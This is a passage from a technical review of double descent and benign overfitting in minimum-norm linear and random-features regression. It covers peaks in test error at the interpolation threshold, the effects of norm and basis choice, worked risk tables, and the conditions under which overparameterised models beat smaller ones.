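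The ℓ1 rule suits problems in which only a few features matter. For such problems with independent Gaussian features of equal variance, Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021) proved in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* that the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ1 fit is close to σ²/log(p/n) when p is much larger than n. One of their simulations used n = 400, p = 20,000 and a single relevant feature with a coefficient of 1. At σ² = 1, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.26. The minimum-ℓ2 fit recovers only about 2% of the true coefficient on average, since n/p is 1/50, and has an excess risk of about 1, no better than predicting zero.

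The ℓ1 fit is more sensitive to noise, though. When the labels are pure noise, the minimum-ℓ2 fit has a much smaller error. The ℓ1 error also falls very slowly as features are added. Halving it from 0.26 would take a million features instead of 20,000. Wang and colleagues also cite a lower bound on the excess risk of any exact fit in this setting. The bound is about σ²n/(p − n), which equals σ² when there are twice as many features as data points.

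Ju and colleagues studied how the ℓ1 error changes as p grows with n fixed. In their simulations with 500 data points, the second descent is slower than the ℓ2 one but lasts over a far wider range of p. Signal strength barely affects it, whereas a stronger signal raises the ℓ2 error. Eventually the ℓ1 error rises again, because among enough irrelevant features some will closely resemble the useful ones on the training data by chance. They also note that neither exact fit reaches an error as low as that of the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm. Their theorem supports the trend in ℓ1 error only in extreme cases. Even when only one feature matters, the theorem requires more than 100,000 data points and more than 10²⁴ features, so the simulations are better evidence for ordinary sizes.

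Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study norms other than ℓ2 partly because some training methods favour them. Gradient descent from zero leads to the minimum-ℓ2 fit, but Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, leads in some settings to the fit whose largest coefficient is as small as possible (the minimum-ℓ∞ fit). They asked when minimum-norm fits show benign overfitting, meaning that the excess risk goes to zero as data grow even though the fit reproduces noisy labels exactly. Earlier results for norms other than ℓ2 had mostly assumed Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir proved that benign overfitting can occur without that assumption for every ℓp norm with 1 < p ≤ ∞.

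A counterexample for ℓ1 has one feature that is +1 or −1 at random and a huge number of others that are +s or −s, for some s below 1. With enough of these small features, every pattern of signs across the n training points appears in some column. The minimum ℓ1 norm needed to fit the errors left by the first feature is then the largest error divided by s. So the ℓ1 rule chooses the first coefficient mainly to reduce the largest error, and a few very noisy labels can determine its value. With Gaussian features, the norm depends on the sum of squared errors instead, which is much more stable.

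In this example, with probability at least 1/5, the excess risk is at least σ² log(n)/9, a bound that grows with the number of data points n. But the construction needs more than 2n × 2ⁿ features, which is about 20,000 for ten data points and more than 10³² for a hundred. The bound is also modest, since it exceeds σ² only when n is above about 8,000. In the paper's small experiment, which is closer to ordinary practice, the minimum-ℓ1 fit was clearly worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits with 75 data points and 2,000 features made from cosine waves.

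### Rewriting the same functions in a different basis

Even with the norm fixed, the fit that the rule chooses depends on which basis the analyst uses for the features. The polynomial 2x² − 1 has coefficients −1, 0 and 2 in terms of 1, x and x², so its squared coefficients sum to 5. In the Chebyshev basis, whose members are the polynomials cos(k arccos x), it is the member with k = 2, so its squared coefficients sum to 1. The two bases describe the same polynomials, but the minimum-norm rule can pick a different one in each.

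Wein and Wojtowytsch explored this with polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1, without label noise. When the number of coefficients equals the number of points, only one polynomial fits. If the points are equally spaced, that polynomial can swing wildly near the ends of the interval, even for a smooth target such as 1/(1 + 25x²), and adding points makes the swings larger. Many authors compare this effect, known in numerical analysis as the Runge phenomenon, to the peak in double descent. Wein and Wojtowytsch asked what happens at much higher degree.

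With the Chebyshev basis and the ℓ2 norm, the fitted polynomial provably approaches zero nearly everywhere as the degree grows and the data stay fixed. It still passes through every data point, but in ever narrower spikes. The rule penalises rapidly wiggling and gentle polynomials equally, so spikes fit the points with the smallest norm. The error falls from its peak, but only to the error of predicting zero. A constant fitted by least squares usually has a lower error, so the larger model tends to do worse than the smallest one despite the second descent.

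They conjecture that the same thing happens with the Legendre basis, another standard family, but very slowly, because the weights shrink only like one over the logarithm of the degree. With 15 data points and degree 1,000, the Legendre fit still roughly followed the target.

In the ordinary basis of powers of x, they mainly studied the ℓ1 norm, and the results depended strongly on the target function. If the target is a power series with no negative coefficients, such as eˣ, the high-degree fit stays close to it between the data points. For eˣ on the interval from 0 to 1 with 11 equally spaced points, their theorem shows that the error is below one part in a billion in the limit of high degree. But for |x| and 1/(1 + 25x²), the fits in their experiments swung widely near the ends of the interval. This happened even when the points were placed so that the lowest-degree exact fit converges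 to the target as the number of points grows.

Wein and Wojtowytsch also rescaled the Chebyshev polynomials, dividing each by a number that grows with its degree. Polynomials that oscillate more then need larger coefficients to contribute the same amount, so the minimum-norm rule favours smoother ones. On the target 1/(1 + 36x²) with equally spaced points, this version does produce double descent.

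## Why does test error peak when parameters equal data points?

At the interpolation threshold, a linear model normally has only one exact fit, so there is no other fit with smaller coefficients for the minimum-norm rule to select. That fit must reproduce every error in the labels, which usually requires very large coefficients.

### What small singular values do to noise

Suppose that the labels are y = Xβ + ε, where β is the list of true coefficients and ε is the noise. Hold the training inputs fixed and redraw only the noise. Hastie and colleagues give the variance of the minimum-norm fit as

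V = (σ²/n) × trace(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Here Σ is the true covariance matrix of the features, and Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is its estimate from the training inputs. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The superscript ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces each nonzero eigenvalue with its reciprocal and leaves zero eigenvalues unchanged.

If the features are independent and have variance 1, the formula becomes

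V = σ² × (1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + …),

where the d's are the nonzero singular values of X. Each singular value belongs to one direction in feature space, and its square is the sum of the training inputs' squared components along that direction. A direction in which the inputs don't vary at all adds nothing to the variance, because the minimum-norm fit has no component there. But a direction in which they vary only slightly adds a huge term.

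Two training inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), show how a model with as many parameters as data points can amplify label noise. If the true coefficients are (1, 1), the correct labels are 2 and 2.1. Suppose an error of 0.1 turns the second label into 2.2. The only exact fit is then (0, 2), so an error of about 5% in one label has reduced one coefficient to zero and doubled the other. The input matrix has singular values 2.05 and 0.049. If the label errors are independent with variance σ², the fitted coefficients have a total variance of 421σ², nearly all of it due to the smaller singular value.

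Adding a third training input, (1, −1), cuts the variance to 0.74σ². Giving the two original inputs a third feature instead, equal to 1 for the first and −1 for the second, cuts it to exactly the same value. Either change raises the smallest singular value to 1.41. Test error falls on both sides of the peak because extra data and extra features both move the model away from the point where the inputs barely differ in some direction.

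### Why the weak direction appears at p = n

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains why random data produce such a weak direction near the threshold. Take 1,000 independent features with variance 1, and suppose that 999 training inputs already cover 999 of the 1,000 directions. The next input has a length of about 32, but its component along the one remaining direction is typically about 1, so the data vary only slightly in that direction. If only 500 inputs had arrived, the next one would have a component of about 22 outside the directions they covered.

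*On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) relates the excess risk of gradient descent to the smallest positive eigenvalue of Σ̂, which falls and then rises again as features are added. By the Bai–Yin law, a result about large random matrices, this eigenvalue is near (1 − √γ)² when the true variance is 1 in every direction. That is 0.086 at γ = 0.5, 0.003 at γ = 0.9, 0.002 at γ = 1.1 and 0.17 at γ = 2. With 100 data points and 90 features, the variance of the training inputs in some direction is nearly 400 times smaller than that of new inputs.

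Numerical analysts measure the same weakness with the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. *Double descent in the condition number* (2019) plots this ratio for random Gaussian matrices and shows that it is largest when the matrix is square. A large condition number also magnifies rounding errors in computation, which is probably why Belkin's group needed a tiny penalty to compute some of its fits near the threshold in 2019.

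For Gaussian features, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the average test error exactly, without assuming that n and p are large. When p > n, the variance is σ² times a sum over the training inputs, in which each input contributes one divided by its squared distance from the space that the others span. Each contribution averages 1/(p − n − 1), so the average variance is σ²n/(p − n − 1). When p < n, it is σ²p/(n − p − 1). The average is infinite when p equals n − 1, n or n + 1. Any single fit still has a finite error, but occasionally one input falls almost exactly in the space that the others span, and the resulting errors are large enough to make the average infinite.

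### The excess risk on both sides of the threshold

Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together with γ = p/n fixed. For independent features with variance 1, and true coefficients with squared norm r², the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit approaches

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

Below the threshold, the whole excess risk is variance. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The squared norm of the fitted coefficients follows a similar pattern. It approaches r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it. With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, so that the signal-to-noise ratio is 5, the formulas give:

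| γ = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared norm of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of 5. The fitted model does worse than that for any γ between 0.83 and 1.25, which with 200 data points means 167 to 250 features. Past the threshold, the excess risk falls to a minimum of about 3.47 near γ = 1.8, then rises back towards 5. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 or less, the minimum-norm fit does not beat predicting zero at any γ above 1.

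The bias rises because the n training inputs span a shrinking share of the p directions. On average, the fit loses a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared length of the true coefficients.

The variance falls as p grows past n because fitting the noise takes smaller changes to the coefficients. When p is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length of about p. Adding a small multiple of one input to the coefficients therefore changes the prediction at that input and hardly affects the other training points. Fitting an error ε this way adds a vector of length ε/√p to the coefficients. All n errors together add a squared length of about σ²n/p, which is 0.1σ² when there are ten features per data point. The fit still reproduces every error exactly, but the errors have little influence on new predictions. *What Interpolators Store and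 What They Express* (2026) distinguishes storing noise from expressing it. Every exact fit stores the same amount of label noise, but the amount expressed in predictions peaks near p = n, along with the test error, and then falls as the noise spreads over more directions.

The table also shows that a smaller norm does not always mean lower excess risk. Between γ = 2 and γ = 10, the squared norm drops from 3.5 to 0.61, but the excess risk rises from 3.5 to 4.61 because the shrinkage that suppresses the noise also suppresses the signal. All features here have the same variance and none can stand in for another, so nothing makes up for the lost signal. Whether test error in the second descent can fall below that of the best small model depends on whether the features differ in usefulness or variance, or whether the models leave out some relevant features.

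The variance in these figures includes only variation from redrawing the label noise. Nakkiran also redraws the inputs, which moves part of the lost signal from bias to variance. At γ = 2 in the table, this would make the squared bias 1.25 and the variance 2.25, but the total would stay at 3.5.

### More data can make predictions worse

The isotropic formula, which assumes that every direction has the same variance, describes a different problem at each γ as the model grows, because the true relationship always involves all p features in the model, with the same total strength r². The curve therefore has no first descent, only the explosion and the recovery. If p stays fixed and n varies, the formula describes a single problem, which is how Nakkiran used it.

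Nakkiran's example has 1,000 features, true coefficients with a squared norm of 1, and noise with σ = 0.1, so σ² is only 0.01. When n is below 1,000, the excess risk is about

(1 − n/1000) + 0.01 × n/(1000 − n).

Test error is 0.51 with 500 data points and 0.19 with 900, but 1.00 with 990, which is no better than predicting zero. It falls back to 0.19 at about 1,050 data points and reaches 0.01 by 2,000. Someone with 1,000 data points would therefore get a much lower test error by discarding 100 of them.

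An extra data point can raise test error because it has two opposing effects. It reveals one more direction of the true coefficients, which lowers the squared bias by 1/1,000, but it also adds a noisy label to fit, which raises V. By Nakkiran's estimate, each point multiplies 1 + V/σ² by about 1 + 1/(p − n), where n is the number of points already in the data. The 500th point raises that quantity by about 0.2%, while the 1,000th doubles it. The two effects cancel at about 900 points, and after that each new point raises test error until the number of points passes the threshold.

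Extra data shouldn't increase a sensible procedure's test error, since the procedure could always ignore the extra points. The increase is therefore a defect of unpenalised fitting, not of the data, and a well-chosen penalty removes it. Nakkiran called it "extremely unsatisfying" that the most popular way of training neural networks can have the same defect.

### Three things that have to coincide

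A small singular value does no damage on its own. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, wrote the error of a single prediction in a form that separates the causes. At a new input x, the prediction differs from that of the best possible linear model by

(x·v₁)(u₁·e)/d₁ + (x·v₂)(u₂·e)/d₂ + …,

plus, when p > n, the error from the lost signal. The vector v₁ is the direction in feature space that belongs to the singular value d₁, and u₁ is the matching pattern across the n training examples. The list e holds the errors that the best possible linear model makes on the training labels.

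A term is large only if the training inputs barely vary along its direction, the new input has a sizeable component along it, and the errors e partly follow the matching pattern. When all three happen, the fitted coefficient in that direction is badly wrong, and the prediction multiplies it by a component much larger than any in the training inputs.

The group checked this on three real datasets (house prices in California, the progression of diabetes, and life expectancy by country), holding the features fixed and varying the number of data points. Test error spiked at n = p on all three. A later version, *Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts), disabled each cause separately. Setting the small singular values to zero shrank or removed the spike, and so did projecting the test inputs onto the main directions of the training inputs. To remove the errors e, the group replaced every label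 with the prediction of a linear model fitted to the entire dataset, so that a linear model could be exactly right, and the spike disappeared.

The first of these interventions is a kind of regularisation, so it is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the other two. Another experiment also supports the account. The group raised test error by a factor of ten to a thousand, without changing the training error, by shifting the training errors along the pattern that belongs to the smallest singular value.

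*Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the error explodes only at inputs the model was not trained on, which is why the classical formula for error on fresh labels at the training inputs has no peak.

### A peak without label noise

The errors e can come from noise, from relevant features that the model lacks, or from a curved relationship that no linear model can match. Belkin, Hsu and Xu's formula treats the features left out of the model as extra noise. One of their examples has 40 data points, 100 candidate features, true coefficients with a squared norm of 1, and a noise variance of 0.04. A model with 38 randomly chosen features leaves out 0.62 of the squared norm on average. The formula gives it a test error of (0.62 + 0.04) × 39 = 25.7, compared with 1.04 for predicting zero. Without label noise, the test error would still be 24.2.

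A finite set of random waves cannot represent the right answer exactly, and the part it misses acts like noise. This probably explains the peak that Belkin's group found on handwritten digits in 2019, even though nearly all the labels were correct.

Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, proved that the same thing happens with waves instead of Gaussian features. Their signal is a sum of D waves with random coefficients, whose squares sum to 1 on average. The analyst observes the signal at about n of D points and fits about p of the waves, all chosen at random. For large D and p > n, with perfect labels, the squared error in the coefficients approaches

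1 − 2n/D + (1 − n/D) × n/(p − n).

With D = 1,024 and n = 256, the error is 3.5 at p = 320 and 0.75 when the model includes all 1,024 waves. In the limit, the error is infinite at p = n. Label noise only multiplies the diverging term by 1 + σ². Xu and colleagues also derived the formula for p < n, which earlier work on this model lacked, and simulations with 512 and 1,024 waves matched their results closely.

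When the model includes every wave and the data have no noise, the error is 1 − n/D, which falls steadily to zero as n approaches p, without a peak. The rows of the full wave matrix are at right angles to each other, so every singular value equals 1 however many points the analyst observes. Reaching p = n causes a peak only if it produces a weak direction.

### More than one peak

If weak directions cause the peak, test error should have several peaks when weak directions appear at several dataset sizes. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, found this in a model with p random features and d-dimensional inputs, where p is larger than d. When they increased the number of data points, n, test error could peak at n = d and again at n = p. When they varied p with n fixed, it had only one peak, at p = n.

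In large models of this kind, each nonlinear feature behaves like a weighted sum of the inputs plus some independent noise. The weighted sums vary in only d directions, however many features there are, and their variation in the weakest direction is smallest when n = d. The noise varies in all p directions, and its variation in the weakest direction nearly vanishes when n = p. At n = d, the noise also adds variation in the directions where the weighted sums vary least, so test error peaks there but does not diverge. This peak was clearest for tanh, an S-shaped function that is almost linear for small inputs, and only when the label noise was stronger than the signal.

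The peak at n = d comes only from label noise, while the peak at n = p also comes from the random draw of the features, so it appears even when the labels have no noise. Averaging ten models with separately drawn features, or adding a ridge penalty, shrank the peak at n = p but barely changed the one at n = d. Fully trained neural networks with 196 inputs showed the same two peaks on artificial data. The peak at n = d formed early in training and the peak at n = p much later, because gradient descent learns slowly along weak directions.

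Unequal feature variances can also produce extra peaks in plain linear regression. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe an example with 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1. Test error peaks at 15 data points and again at 30. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who designed covariance matrices that produce any number of peaks.

Messier data don't always have more peaks. Kernel methods on inputs with d equally variable dimensions can have a variance peak each time n passes a whole-number power of d. But *Learning between the peaks* (2026) proves that these peaks flatten towards zero as the inputs' variance becomes concentrated in a few directions, which is common in real data.

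Extra peaks can also come from ordinary data preparation. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) traces some of them to the positions of the zeros in X and gives a rule for the number and location of the peaks. In one experiment, the curve for 100 data points had a single peak, but it had several after data augmentation added copies of the data with small blocks of features shuffled.

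## When does a model with more parameters than data beat every smaller one?

A second descent lowers test error from its peak, but the error does not always reach the level of the best small model. In the simplest linear setting it never reaches that level, partly because of how that setting compares models of different sizes.

### Thresholds when the model contains every relevant feature

In the isotropic model, the excess risk of least squares below the threshold goes to zero as γ does. Above the threshold, the excess risk never falls below σ²(2√SNR − 1), so the lowest point of the curve is always on the underparameterised side. With an SNR of 5 and σ² = 1, the best overparameterised model has an excess risk of 3.47, and least squares with any γ below about 0.78 does better.

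Hastie and colleagues also compare the fit with predicting zero, which has an excess risk of r². Above the threshold, the minimum-norm fit recovers r²/γ of the signal and adds σ²/(γ − 1) of variance. It beats predicting zero only if the first quantity is larger than the second, which rearranges to

SNR > γ/(γ − 1).

If the SNR is 1 or less, the fit doesn't beat predicting zero at any γ above 1. If the SNR is greater than 1, it does so only when γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1). This requires more than 2 features per data point at an SNR of 2, and more than 11 at an SNR of 1.1. The gain at an SNR of 1.1 is negligible, since the best large model has an excess risk of 1.098σ², against 1.1σ² for predicting zero.

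### Why a fair comparison needs a model that omits something

The isotropic curve describes a different problem at each model size, so even its small models include every feature that affects the outcome. This amounts to assuming that someone has already picked the right features.

In practice the problem is fixed, and the analyst chooses how many features to include. A small model then omits part of the signal, and statisticians call such a model misspecified. Write the label as

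y = x·β + w·θ + ε,

where x holds the p features in the model and w holds the ones it lacks. Let r² be the total squared norm of β and θ together, and let κ be the share of r² that belongs to β. If all the features are independent with variance 1, the isotropic formula gives the risk after three changes:

1. A regression on x cannot distinguish w·θ from random error, so the noise variance rises from σ² to σ² + r²(1 − κ).
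2. The signal available to the model falls from r² to r²κ.
3. New inputs also have features that the model lacks, which adds r²(1 − κ) to the excess risk however good the fit is.

The excess risk is therefore

- r²(1 − κ) + [σ² + r²(1 − κ)] × γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,
- r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + [σ² + r²(1 − κ)]/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

In both formulas the first term is omitted signal and the last is variance. The middle term in the second formula is the bias from shrinkage.

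Hastie and colleagues let the omitted share fall as the model grows, according to 1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a). A larger a means that the early features capture the signal faster. With a = 1.5, a model with as many features as data points still misses 35% of the signal. For an SNR of 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values, rounded to two decimals:

| γ = p/n | Omitted signal | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
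|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.33 | 0 | 0.59 | 4.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0 | 3.72 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 4.94 |
| 3.5 | 0.52 | 3.20 | 0.61 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 4.38 | 0.13 | 4.64 |

Predicting zero has an excess risk of 5. The best small model has about one feature per ten data points and barely improves on this, with a risk of 4.93. Adding more features captures more signal, but the variance grows faster because the omitted signal still adds to the noise. The best large model has 3.5 features per data point and a risk of 4.33, so here it beats every smaller one.

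The winning model's excess risk is only 13% lower than that of predicting zero. Past γ = 3.5, this advantage shrinks because new features add little signal, while the minimum-norm fit puts ever smaller coefficients on the features it already had. The excess risk climbs back towards 5.

The outcome depends heavily on a. At the same SNR of 5:

| a | Signal omitted at p = n | Best excess risk with γ < 1 | Best excess risk with γ > 1 |
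|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.00 (no features) | 4.62 (γ ≈ 5.5) |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4.93 (γ ≈ 0.1) | 4.33 (γ ≈ 3.5) |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.66 (γ ≈ 0.34) | 3.76 (γ ≈ 2.2) |
| 5 | 3% | 2.22 (γ ≈ 0.41) | 3.52 (γ ≈ 1.9) |

The best small and large models have equal error near a = 2.85, where a model with p = n omits about 14% of the signal. The large model wins if that omitted share is greater. If it is smaller, a model with about a third as many features as data points already captures most of the signal, and larger models do worse. Hastie and colleagues give a simpler condition that guarantees a win for the large model, a ≤ 1 + 1/SNR, which is 1.2 here. With an SNR of 1 or less, no large model in this setting beats predicting zero for any value of a.

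### Features chosen at random and features chosen well

The value of a represents how good the analyst is at putting the useful features first. In their paper on weak features, Belkin and colleagues compared the two extremes, using D independent Gaussian candidate features, each with variance 1.

Suppose first that the analyst picks features at random. With p of the D features, the model captures a share p/D of the signal on average. Below the threshold, every added feature makes the test error worse, so the best small model has no features at all. Above the threshold, the error falls steadily and reaches its lowest value when the model includes all D. That value beats predicting zero if

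SNR > D/(D − n − 1).

This is almost the same condition as in the isotropic model, with γ = D/n. For 40 data points and 100 candidates, the SNR has to exceed 1.7.

In their example, which has these sizes and an SNR of 25, the model with all 100 features has a test error of 0.67, against 1.04 for predicting zero. The largest model beats every smaller one, but the small models predict very poorly. As Belkin and colleagues acknowledge, the first descent is degenerate, and the best small model is the empty one, which predicts zero.

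Now suppose that the analyst adds features in order of importance, which Belkin and colleagues call "prescient" selection, and that the squared coefficient of the jth feature is proportional to 1/j². With the same 40 data points and the same noise, the best model uses 14 features, which hold 96% of the signal, and has a test error of 0.12. The model with all 100 features still has a test error of 0.67, because that error doesn't depend on how the signal is divided among the features. Models with 14 features chosen at random have an average test error of 1.40, which is worse than predicting zero.

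A 14-feature model can therefore be far better or far worse than the 100-feature model, depending on what the analyst knows about the features. Belkin and colleagues connect the random case to image and speech recognition, where there are many signal-processing features and each is weak on its own. The prescient case is closer to science and medicine, where researchers choose variables because they understand the phenomenon.

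A model built from waves is a tougher test, because its small models are sometimes useful. In the model that Xu and colleagues analysed, the signal has D waves and a total strength of 1, and the error curve has a first descent when n is more than (1 + σ²)/2 times D. When n = 0.75D and σ² = 0.25, for example, the best small model includes about 19% of the waves and has an error of 0.96 in the coefficients, while the model with every wave has an error of 0.44. Xu and colleagues describe the outcome as depending on both the noise and the ratio n/D, but by their formulas it depends only on the noise. The model with every wave is best whenever σ² is below 1, and predicting zero is best whenever it is above 1.

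### Many noisy features and a few hidden factors

The models so far assume that features are unrelated to one another, but real features often are related. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and hundreds of survey answers may reflect a handful of attitudes. When features are related in this way, test error can keep falling however far p rises above n.

Hastie and colleagues capture this with a latent-space model. The label depends on a few hidden factors z₁, …, z_d, plus noise. The analyst observes only p features, each a weighted sum of the factors plus its own independent noise. The weights are scaled so that the factors and the noise each contribute half of every feature's variance.

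Hastie and colleagues derived the risk for this model and checked it in simulations with 20 factors, averaging over 100 repetitions. Past the threshold, the error fell steadily toward its lowest value as γ grew without limit. The figures below use the same formulas, with 400 data points, 20 factors, a signal of strength 1 and a noise variance of 0.2. They include the error from the part of the signal that can't be recovered from the features.

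| Features p | γ = p/n | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 110 (best small model) | 0.275 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.074 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.040 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.015 |

The 4,000-feature model has about a seventh of the excess risk of the best model with fewer features than data points. In the earlier example with unrelated features and a = 1.5, the best large model's excess risk was only about 12% below the best small model's, and that advantage disappears if the model keeps growing.

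Each extra feature helps in two ways. First, it adds another noisy measurement of the same d = 20 factors, and the noise averages out over many measurements. Even with a perfect regression, p features leave a share d/(p + d) of the signal undetermined, which is a half with 20 features, a tenth with 180 and about half a percent with 4,000.

The second concerns which fit the minimum-norm rule chooses. The features vary strongly along the 20 directions that reflect the factors, with variance 1 + p/d (201 with 4,000 features), and weakly along all the others, with variance 1. The minimum-norm fit behaves like ridge regression with a hidden penalty, which is about 9.4 in this example. It keeps a fraction 201/(201 + 9.4), or about 96%, of the true coefficient in each strong direction and about 10% in each weak one. Little of the signal is lost because all of it is in the strong directions. The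 fit can absorb the label noise in the 3,980 weak directions, where new inputs vary too little for the noise to do much harm.

The second effect depends on where the signal lies. If the true coefficients pointed along the weak directions instead, the same fit would lose about 90% of them. Hastie and colleagues show that if the coefficients were spread evenly over all directions, the curve would look much like the isotropic one, with bias rising as p grows.

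*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in an extreme case, a linear model whose features are each the label plus independent noise of variance 1. This is in effect a latent-space model with one factor, the label itself. No single feature predicts the label well, but the average of a thousand does.

### Random nonlinear features

Random features models are intermediate between these linear models and neural networks. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) worked out the exact test error of random features models when the numbers of data points n, random features p and input coordinates d all grow in proportion. They assumed that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the labels depend on them linearly, with noise.

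Past the threshold, bias and variance both fall as p increases, whereas in the isotropic model bias rises. Hastie and colleagues point out that the latent-space model explains the difference. A random feature such as max(v·x, 0) splits into a weighted sum of the inputs and a leftover that behaves like independent noise. For this function, the weighted sum has about 2.75 times the variance of the leftover. The d input coordinates therefore act as the hidden factors, and each new random feature is another noisy measurement of them.

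Sample size matters through the ratio n/d. When the SNR is 2 and excess risk is scaled so that predicting zero scores 1, Mei and Montanari's formulas give a very large model with almost no penalty an excess risk of 0.51 at n = d, 0.29 at n = 2d and 0.05 at n = 10d. At n = 10d, the best model with fewer features than data points has about 2.5 features per input coordinate and an excess risk of 0.40.

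The required SNR is also lower than in the isotropic model. A very large model beats predicting zero when the SNR exceeds about 0.62 with n = d, or about 0.10 with n = 10d. In the isotropic model, the required SNR is above 1 because the signal fills all p directions, and n data points reveal a shrinking share of them as p grows. Here the signal has only d directions, so ten data points per direction are enough to estimate it despite heavy noise.

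Mei and Montanari prove that bias and variance fall with p past the threshold, but they base their claim that the error is lowest at the largest p on the cases they plotted. They also let the penalty go to zero only after the sizes have grown, and conjecture that the exact minimum-norm fit behaves the same way. Random features in this regime learn only the linear part of the true relationship. Any nonlinear part acts as extra noise during the fit and stays in the test error however large the model is. The relevant SNR is therefore the linear signal divided by the sum of the noise and the nonlinear part. In one set of simulations, three target functions with the same total of noise and nonlinearity, but quite different mixtures of the two, gave nearly identical error curves.

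Large models can have more of an advantage in classification. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) studies classifiers trained on only some of the available features, under two models of two-class data. In both, at every signal-to-noise ratio plotted, the classifier with the lowest classification error was large enough to fit every training label. The best number of features still depended on the data.

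All these comparisons are between unpenalised fits. If the analyst instead tunes a ridge penalty at each model size, the noise thresholds disappear. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) showed in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* that the test error of random-feature regression then falls with every increase in the number of features, for any task. Their derivation treats the features as Gaussian, an approximation that closely matched their experiments on real data. The result supports the claim that large models beat small ones, but not that exact fits beat penalised ones. Simon and colleagues note that any fitting does harm if the labels are pure noise.

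### Where the smaller model wins

The clearest case for a small model is a problem with a few relevant features and many irrelevant ones. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated such a problem with 50 training points and 20 relevant features, fitting models with 5 to 5,000 features and repeating each setting 500 times. Models with fewer than 20 features used only some of the relevant ones, the 20-feature model used exactly those 20, and larger models added irrelevant ones. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, test error was lowest at 20 features. It spiked at 50 features and fell again, but levelled off well above its minimum.

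At an SNR below 1, the largest models did better than any model with fewer than 50 features because they had learned almost nothing. At an SNR of 0.5, least squares on the 20 correct features adds about 0.69σ² of variance, while the entire signal has a variance of only 0.5σ², so predicting zero would beat the correct model. A minimum-norm fit with 5,000 features and 50 data points shrinks the true coefficients to 1% of their size on average, so its predictions are close to zero.

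Werner also corrupted the training labels, adding 100 to between a tenth and a half of them. This greatly increased the test error of small models at every SNR. With 5,000 features, the test error was comparable to the error with clean labels, and lower than that of several methods designed to resist corrupted data. Strong shrinkage explains much of this robustness too, since it suppresses the outliers along with everything else. The advantage of large models largely disappeared when the features had a mean of 5 instead of 0, because the error past the peak fell only to about that of the smallest models.

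A small model also does better if the analyst can find the hidden factors. In the latent-space example with 400 data points, an analyst who observed the 20 factors directly could fit 20 coefficients and have an excess risk of 0.011, slightly below the 0.015 of the model with 40,000 noisy features.

### Conditions for the larger model to win

An unpenalised minimum-norm model with more features than data points tends to beat every smaller unpenalised model under these conditions:

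- Many features, or hidden factors that many features reflect, carry the signal, so any model with p < n has to leave out a lot of it. If a third as many features as data points already capture nearly everything, the smaller model wins.
- The signal lies along directions in which the features vary most. The larger model can still win when all directions have equal variance, but then it has a best size, and growing past that size makes it worse. If the signal lies mainly in low-variance directions, shrinkage removes most of it.
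- The noise is low compared with the signal, counting as noise whatever the model cannot represent. With equal-variance features the SNR has to exceed 1, and γ has to exceed SNR/(SNR − 1). When a few factors drive everything, a much lower SNR is enough if there are many data points per factor.
- Nobody knows in advance which few features matter. Someone who does know can fit only those and usually do better, as the 14 well-chosen features did against all 100.

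## When does fitting noisy labels exactly do little harm?

In the latent-space example, fitting every error in the training labels barely increased prediction error. Bartlett and colleagues worked out which covariance eigenvalues make this increase shrink to zero as the training set grows, and called the phenomenon benign overfitting.

### A few strong directions and many weak ones

Suppose that a few directions in feature space have high variance and carry the signal, while a great many others have low variances that sum to T. If there are enough of these weak directions, the components of any two training inputs along them are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about T. The weak directions then add about T to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ and almost nothing to the other entries, as a ridge penalty of T would. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits the strong directions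 about as ridge regression would, and uses the weak ones to fit the rest of the labels.

Estimating k strong coefficients from n points adds about σ²k/n to the excess risk, as in ordinary least squares. In a weak direction with variance s, fitting all n label errors produces a coefficient whose square is about nσ²s/T². New inputs have variance s along that direction, so it adds about nσ²s²/T² to the excess risk. Together, the weak directions add about σ²n times the sum of their squared variances, divided by T².

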